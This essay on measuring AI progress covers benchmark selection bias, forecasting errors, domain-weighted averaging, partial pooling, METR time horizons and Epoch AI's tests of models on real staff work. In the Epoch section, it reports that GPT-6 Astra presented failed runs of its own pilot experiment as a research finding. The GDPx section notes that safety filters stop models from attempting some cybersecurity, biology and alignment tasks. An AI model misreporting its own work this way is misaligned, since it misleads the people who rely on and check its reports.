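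Companies can also understate their progress in words. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. The difference is tiny, but a factor of 2 was the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

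### Why forecasters expected too little

Even if published gains are too high, recent experience counts against expecting slower progress than they imply. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

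| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

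Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, so a typical forecaster underestimated progress by even more. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Lowering these forecasts of progress further to allow for benchmark selection bias would have made them less accurate.

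Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. Todd also misjudged how low scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Neither error has much to do with whether published gains were representative, and together they outweighed any exaggeration from selective benchmarks.

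Revenue matters because companies can't raise it by choosing a favourable test. But the largest forecasting errors in the table are in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The revenue forecast was much closer, and forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This pattern fits the view that benchmarks exaggerate progress on typical work, even though progress was faster than people expected.

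Forecasts of whole systems are a poor test of the gains from single techniques, because a system combines many techniques with more compute and better data. Suppose a forecaster expects five new techniques, each with a threefold gain, for a combined gain of 243-fold. If fifteen techniques arrive, each with only a twofold gain, the combined gain is about 33,000-fold. The forecaster greatly underestimated progress despite overestimating the gain from each technique, because there were more techniques than expected.

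### When the largest gain matters more than the typical one

An accurate estimate of the typical gain can still be too low for assessing a specific danger. A criminal with a stolen model can try several techniques on one harmful task and keep whichever works best. If five techniques have a typical gain of 3 on that task, with real differences between them of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the best will have a gain of about 11 on average. That is about what the criminal can achieve, though it would badly overstate what a technique usually does.

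Understated gains affect when a developer should introduce protections. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which the developer introduces them before a model reaches the level known to be dangerous. Suppose plain models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. A developer who allows for a gain of 3 would introduce protections at about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and so would release without protections a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵. With a gain of 11, that model would perform like one trained with 2.2 × 10²⁶, which is past the danger level. The buffer also has to cover other people's techniques, because fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% as much as the original training, which many people can afford.

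The largest gain must still be measured on the dangerous task itself. Minerva's gain of 1,700 on MATH is no reason to expect a similar gain in planning a chemical synthesis. An assessor should also rerun the test that produced the best result, since part of a record gain may be luck. Lifland and colleagues came to favour testing dangerous capabilities directly, with benchmarks designed for them, rather than estimating the gain on an average task.

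## How can analysis by domain reduce the bias?

Lifland and colleagues were already doing a rough analysis by domain when they discounted published gains. They multiplied each gain by the share of five domains, or groups of related tasks, that the technique helps. WebGPT helps in two of the five, so its gain of 20 became 20 × 2/5 = 8.

### Testing the one-fifth rule

The rule shrinks the gain itself rather than its logarithm, so it gives WebGPT a gain of 8 instead of about 3.3, and it turns a gain of 2 in one domain into 0.4, an apparent harm. For a technique that helps in only one domain, the rule and the logarithmic average agree at a gain of about 7.5. Above that, the rule's estimate is too high, and the error grows quickly. Minerva's gain of 1,700 on MATH would become 340 under the rule, but 4.4 under the logarithmic average.

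The arithmetic is easy to fix by raising the gain to the power of one fifth or two fifths instead of multiplying it by that fraction, but choosing the right fraction is harder. Lifland and colleagues had two results for WebGPT, above 15 and above 220, both from question-answering benchmarks. They chose two fifths because they thought WebGPT would also help a little with other tasks. If they had counted only question answering, the logarithmic average would have been 1.8 instead of 3.3.

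They also seldom applied the rule. The next table covers five techniques they had measured in a single domain. CodeT has a model write test cases for its own programs and uses the tests to choose the best program. AlphaCode's selection method picks which of thousands of candidate programs to submit. The last two columns count only the measured domain.

| Technique | Domain tested | Measured gain | Figure entered | One-fifth rule | Logarithmic average |
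|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Question answering | 20 | 8 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Verifier | Mathematics | 26 | 20 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Parsel with CodeT | Coding | 7 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| AlphaCode's selection | Coding | 6 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| CodeT | Coding | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The logarithmic averages are probably too low, because they treat four untested domains as domains with no gain. A verifier that can pick the best of 100 solutions to a mathematics problem might also be good at picking programs. However, the figures that Lifland and colleagues entered may well be too high. We can't determine the right figures with a formula, because we don't know how the technique performs in the other four domains.

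### A procedure for one domain

Lifland and colleagues concluded that anyone interested in a specific domain should analyse as many of its benchmarks as possible. This avoids guesses about unrelated tasks. It reduces selection bias only if the results don't influence which benchmarks are included, so analysts should choose the benchmarks before they see the results.

1. Name the domain and give its tasks weights. For a company that maintains software, these might be 60% for fixing bugs, 30% for adding features and 10% for reviewing code.
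2. Write down the rules for which benchmarks are eligible, and list every benchmark that meets them, before running anything. One sensible rule is that the plain model must score between 10% and 90%, since gains are hard to interpret where the baseline is flat.
3. Run the same models with and without the technique. Put equal effort into tuning both versions, give them the same amount of computation per question where possible, and repeat the runs.
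4. Report every result, including those where the technique does harm, and explain any benchmark that dropped out along the way.
5. Give the weighted mean on the logarithmic scale, together with the spread of the results.

Suppose the software company finds two eligible benchmarks for each kind of task and gets these gains:

| Task | Weight | Gains on the two benchmarks | Logarithmic average |
|---|---|---|---|
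| Fixing bugs | 60% | 4 and 9 | 6.0 |
| Adding features | 30% | 2 and 3 | 2.4 |
| Reviewing code | 10% | 1 and 0.8 | 0.9 |

The weighted average gain is 3.8. A developer who published only the best result would have reported 9, and weighting the six benchmarks equally would give 2.4.

The six results vary widely, so these estimates are uncertain. If we treat the results as a random sample and ignore the weights, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 0.9 to 6. The 95% interval for the gain on a seventh benchmark of the same sort is much wider, about 0.2 to 29. A manager who wants to know whether the technique will help with a particular project needs this wider interval.

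The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how many benchmarks a domain needs. If gains have a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude, it takes about 11 benchmarks to estimate the average gain to within a factor of two, and about 24 for a factor of 1.6. These numbers assume that the benchmarks are independent. Two collections of similar bug reports provide less information than two independent benchmarks would.

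### Who should run the test

Statisticians have argued for tests of this kind for years. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster found no paper whose authors judged their own new method worse than existing ones. They set three conditions for what they call a neutral comparison study. Its main purpose must be to compare methods, not to promote a new one. Its authors must be reasonably neutral, which includes being about equally familiar with all the methods, and they must choose the datasets, methods and measures of success rationally.

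Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017) take the idea further in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* by comparing datasets to the patients in a clinical trial. Doctors who run a trial decide in advance which patients are eligible and how many they need, and they can't drop a patient because the drug didn't work. The analogy is imperfect because a trial recruits from a definite population of patients, while nobody has a list of all the datasets that could exist.

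Equal familiarity matters because a skilled user can get more out of a method than a beginner. A retest of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, shows how large this effect can be. Developers of new optimizers had claimed that theirs trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten optimizers on models of four sizes, with several amounts of training data, and tuned each one's settings separately.

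The best optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Part of the original advantage came from poor settings for AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a recipe that earlier papers had copied made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. Wen and colleagues also found that one optimizer could be ahead partway through training and behind at the end, so comparing them early could give the wrong ranking.

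Three of the four authors had earlier proposed their own optimizer, Sophia, but they had no new method to promote in this paper. Its results concern initial training, and the gains shrank because of tuning and model size, not because the tasks changed. A team could therefore choose its benchmarks perfectly and still report a gain of 2 when the real gain is 1.1. Choosing benchmarks in advance doesn't correct for unequal tuning, so the third step of the procedure also includes equal tuning.

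### When one domain contains very different tasks

Minerva's gain was 1,700 on MATH but 5 on GSM8K, although both are mathematics benchmarks. The logarithmic average, 92, is far from both. These gains differ by a factor of 340, whereas Toolformer's results in different domains differed by a factor of about 20. Someone who looked up "mathematics" and found only the MATH result would have no warning that it is unrepresentative, since its domain label is correct.

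Narrower domains can help. For example, competition problems and grade-school problems could be averaged separately. But the right division depends on the technique and may become clear only after the results are in. For chain-of-thought prompting, the useful division was between questions with and without an equals sign, which separated questions within the same subjects of a single exam.

Part of the variation comes from how the benchmarks convert ability into points. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index that have the same difficulty but different slopes. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises by 20 points on WeirdML (from 39% to 59%) but by 47 points on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI (from 25% to 72%). Reporting gains in a common unit removes this difference, but it cannot remove the difference for Minerva, which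 remained after the conversion to compute.

Splitting a benchmark by domain leaves less data for each estimate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original time horizon test had just 14 tasks that take a person between one and four hours, although the leading models' progress during 2025 fell in that range. If a model succeeds on half of 14 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is about 13 percentage points. Dividing those tasks among three domains would leave about five in each and raise the standard error for each domain to about 22 points. A change of 20 points in one domain could easily be due to chance.

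### Borrowing from other domains

Partial pooling is a compromise for domains with few results. Using only a domain's own results makes the estimate erratic, while using the average of all domains ignores real differences. Partial pooling mixes the two, and it relies more on a domain's own results when there are more of them:

pooled log gain = w·y + (1 − w)·m, where w = v² / (v² + s²/n)

Here y is the average log gain in the domain, n is the number of benchmarks used to calculate it, and m is the average over all domains. On the logarithmic scale, v is the spread between the domains' true averages, and s is the spread among benchmarks within a domain.

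Suppose a technique has an average gain of 3 over all domains, with v = 0.3 and s = 0.5. Researchers have tested it on one legal benchmark and found a gain of 20. The weight is w = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.25), or about 0.26. On the logarithmic scale, 20 is 1.30 and 3 is 0.48, so the pooled value is 0.26 × 1.30 + 0.74 × 0.48, or about 0.70. The estimated gain in law is therefore 5. If eight legal benchmarks had averaged 20, the weight would have been 0.74 and the estimate about 12.

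The estimate of 5 is uncertain, with a 95% range from about 1.6 to 16 even if we know v, s and m exactly. In practice researchers estimate these from the same results, and they need a fair number of domains to estimate v at all. Pooling also assumes that we have no reason, before seeing the results, to expect a larger or smaller gain in law than in the other domains. It would make no sense, for example, to pull a calculator's gain in translation towards its gain in arithmetic.

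Epoch AI uses partial pooling in its index, though not for domains. It assumes that the slopes of all benchmarks come from one distribution and estimates the width of that distribution from the data. It treats the benchmarks' noise levels in the same way. A benchmark with few scores therefore gets a slope closer to the typical one. The index doesn't assume a shared distribution for the models' capabilities, so the estimate for a model with few scores isn't pulled towards the average.

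Pooling does not correct for selective publication, because it pulls each estimate toward an average that may itself be too high. Suppose the true gain is 3 in every domain, but developers in other domains have published only the best of five results, so their published average is 11. An independent group tests the technique on one legal benchmark and correctly finds a gain of 3. With the same weights, pooling raises the estimate for law to 8, because most of the weight goes to the selected results. Researchers should pool only results from complete, prespecified sets of benchmarks, or else correct for selection first, with all the difficulties of the selection models.

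### Time horizons in different domains

The broadest comparison of progress across domains is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR had already found that models' time horizons on software and research tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. The 2025 paper used public scores on nine existing benchmarks to test whether other kinds of work followed the same pattern.

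The method assumes that longer tasks are harder. If a model has a time horizon of h and a task takes a person time t, then

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own tasks β averages about 0.6. At that value, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

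| Domain | Time horizon of the best models | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubles every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | Doubles about every 20 months |

Time horizons differ across domains far more than most of their growth rates do. Computer use was about two years behind software and mathematics but was improving at a similar pace. If a domain lags software by a constant amount of time, the software trend gives the right growth rate for it but a time horizon that is much too long. Self-driving is the exception, with a horizon that doubled every 20 months. That is growth by a factor of 1.5 per year, compared with a factor of 16 on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest,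 where the horizon doubled about every three months.

METR describes the result for any single benchmark as fairly noisy. One reason is that many leaderboards give only an overall score, which is not enough to work out both h and β, so the researchers assumed that β was 0.6. If a model scores 90% on tasks that all take ten minutes, this assumption gives an estimated horizon of about 127 minutes. If β were really 1.2, the horizon would be only 36 minutes. The researchers saw this problem on LiveCodeBench, where β is much higher than 0.6 and the assumption made growth look too steep.

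Some of the task lengths are also estimates. Nobody had timed people on the mock AIME questions, so Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers, estimated how long each would take from experience of taking the real contest. For video, clip length was a poor guide to difficulty, and the researchers gave no horizon. Price was no better a guide in a benchmark of freelance programming, where OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive jobs.

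The nine benchmarks can't represent the whole economy. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks barely test the skills those jobs require. People may also tend to build benchmarks for domains where they expect progress soon. That would be selection bias at the level of domains, and listing every eligible benchmark wouldn't correct it, because a neglected domain has no benchmarks to list.

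When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, although the figures for the oldest models still came from the earlier version. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The revision therefore strengthens the estimate for software but provides little evidence about fields such as nursing.

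### An index for each domain

Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics and software engineering versions keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability from scores in that domain alone. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general index of 160.

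These versions show differences that the overall average hides. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software. The index for the best models has recently risen by about 14 points per year, so this six-point gap corresponds to about five months of progress.

However, the domain versions cannot show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch AI scales them so that every domain rises at the same overall pace as the general index. Similar slopes for mathematics and software are therefore a result of the scaling, not evidence that progress is even.

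Domain estimates can rest on very little data. A model needs scores on only two benchmarks in a domain, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* specifies that those scores must be between 5% and 95%. Part of the published uncertainty comes from resampling the model's scores at random, with repeats allowed. With two benchmarks A and B, the only possible draws are A twice, B twice, or one of each. If both scores imply the same capability level, resampling adds almost no uncertainty, even though a third benchmark might have given a very different result.

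Cybersecurity shows how a general average can leave out a domain. The general index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a cybersecurity version. Before that, someone worried about hacking could have learned very little about it from the general index.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's staff also tested models on their own jobs instead of looking for more benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, graded by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The first round, in October, used 11 tasks and six models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average.

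In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. None of the six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 percentage points more, although the two nearly tie on Epoch AI's general index. Someone who relied on the index would have treated these two leading models as interchangeable for this work.

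The test covers the work of one small research organisation, so Fable's lead there may not extend to a hospital or a law firm. The size of the lead is also uncertain, and to judge it readers again need the spread across tasks as well as the mean. If the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average over 11 tasks is about 6 points, and a 17-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If the standard deviation is 40 points, the standard error is about 12 points, and chance could reasonably explain the lead.

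The percentages also don't measure how much work the models can take over. Hong and colleagues warn that the criteria a model meets may be the easier ones, and a person would have to check and fix every piece of work. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In general, the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones, which fits the suspicion that easily checked benchmarks overstate progress.

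Even this test involved some selection, which made models look worse. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. If the task had counted equally with the other 11 and the model had scored 100% on it, the model's average would have been 68% instead of 65%. Removing solved tasks is sensible for finding out what models still can't do, but it can distort a trend because the average can stay flat while models improve. Keeping the solved tasks in a separate, fixed list would avoid this.

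### What it costs

A proper test in one domain costs much more than collecting published numbers. Lifland and colleagues imagined a program that runs every combination of techniques on every benchmark, though they expected practical difficulties. Testing the plain model, ten techniques individually and every pair of them requires 56 set-ups. With 12 benchmarks, two models and three repeats, that is 4,032 runs. If one run with the plain model costs $20, a run with LATS, which uses about 160 times as much computation, costs $3,200.

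Work that people must grade is slower still. Hong and colleagues say that their tasks take more effort to evaluate than most standard benchmarks, but better represent real work. A team with a fixed budget may have to choose between 20 cheap, similar benchmarks and a few expensive tasks that are closer to the job. The cheap benchmarks give a more precise average, but they may measure the wrong skills. A reasonable compromise is to run the cheap benchmarks in full and use the expensive tasks to check whether the gain extends to realistic work.

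Good benchmarks can also be scarce. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, and Mantell and Stewart report that only one was graded "Verified". Three were flawed, and the other four could not be judged because there was too little information. A strict quality rule would leave only one of the eight, and relying on a single benchmark brings back the problem the procedure was meant to solve. A looser rule would admit faulty questions. Researchers can at least report the average gain under both rules, as long as they set both before seeing any gains.

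When running the full list is too expensive, the easiest safeguard is to choose benchmarks at random. A random third of the eligible benchmarks gives a less precise average but not a biased one, because a benchmark's chance of inclusion doesn't depend on how well the technique does on it. The draw can be random within each kind of task, so that every kind is represented. If the technique's developers instead pick the third they consider most relevant, their selection is likely to favour it, even if they are honest.

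### Choosing domains after seeing the results

Analysis by domain creates a new opportunity for selection because researchers can choose the domains instead of the benchmarks. Suppose a technique has a typical gain of 3, and its gains in 11 domains have a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude. If researchers decide afterwards that the three worst domains are not relevant, the average gain over the other eight is about 4.9. If they present only the best domain, the reported gain is about 19. The error would remain even if they ran and reported every benchmark in each domain.

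A benchmark's choice of domains can look reasonable even when it is unusual. One example is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write that they chose 11 domains where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. They disclosed these weights when they presented the benchmark, so readers who care about government know to look elsewhere.

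The article also presents a second leaderboard that excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment, because safety filters sometimes stop the leading models from attempting tasks in those domains. This leaderboard also switches to partial credit, to get more information from the very hard tasks in law and finance. Kan and colleagues write that either leaderboard could count as the correct one. That is reasonable, because a refusal matters to a customer who needs the work done but is weak evidence of whether the model could do it.

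The second leaderboard was introduced after the scores were in, and it differs from the main one in both domains and grading. A reader who compares only the two totals can't tell which change moved a model up or down. A rule announced in advance, for example that refusals count as failures in the main table and are excluded from a second one, would have given the same information without leaving room for doubt. The domains are also small, with about 19 of GDPx's 206 tasks in each. For a model that succeeds on 19% of tasks, roughly the top score on the main leaderboard, the standard error within a typical domain is about 9 percentage points.

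Researchers should still look for patterns they did not expect. If a technique turns out to help mainly with contracts, that may be its most useful property, and no list of domains drawn up in advance would have included contracts. Researchers can report the finding as a hypothesis and then test it on contract benchmarks that played no part in producing it. The gain will usually be smaller in the second test because of the winner's curse.
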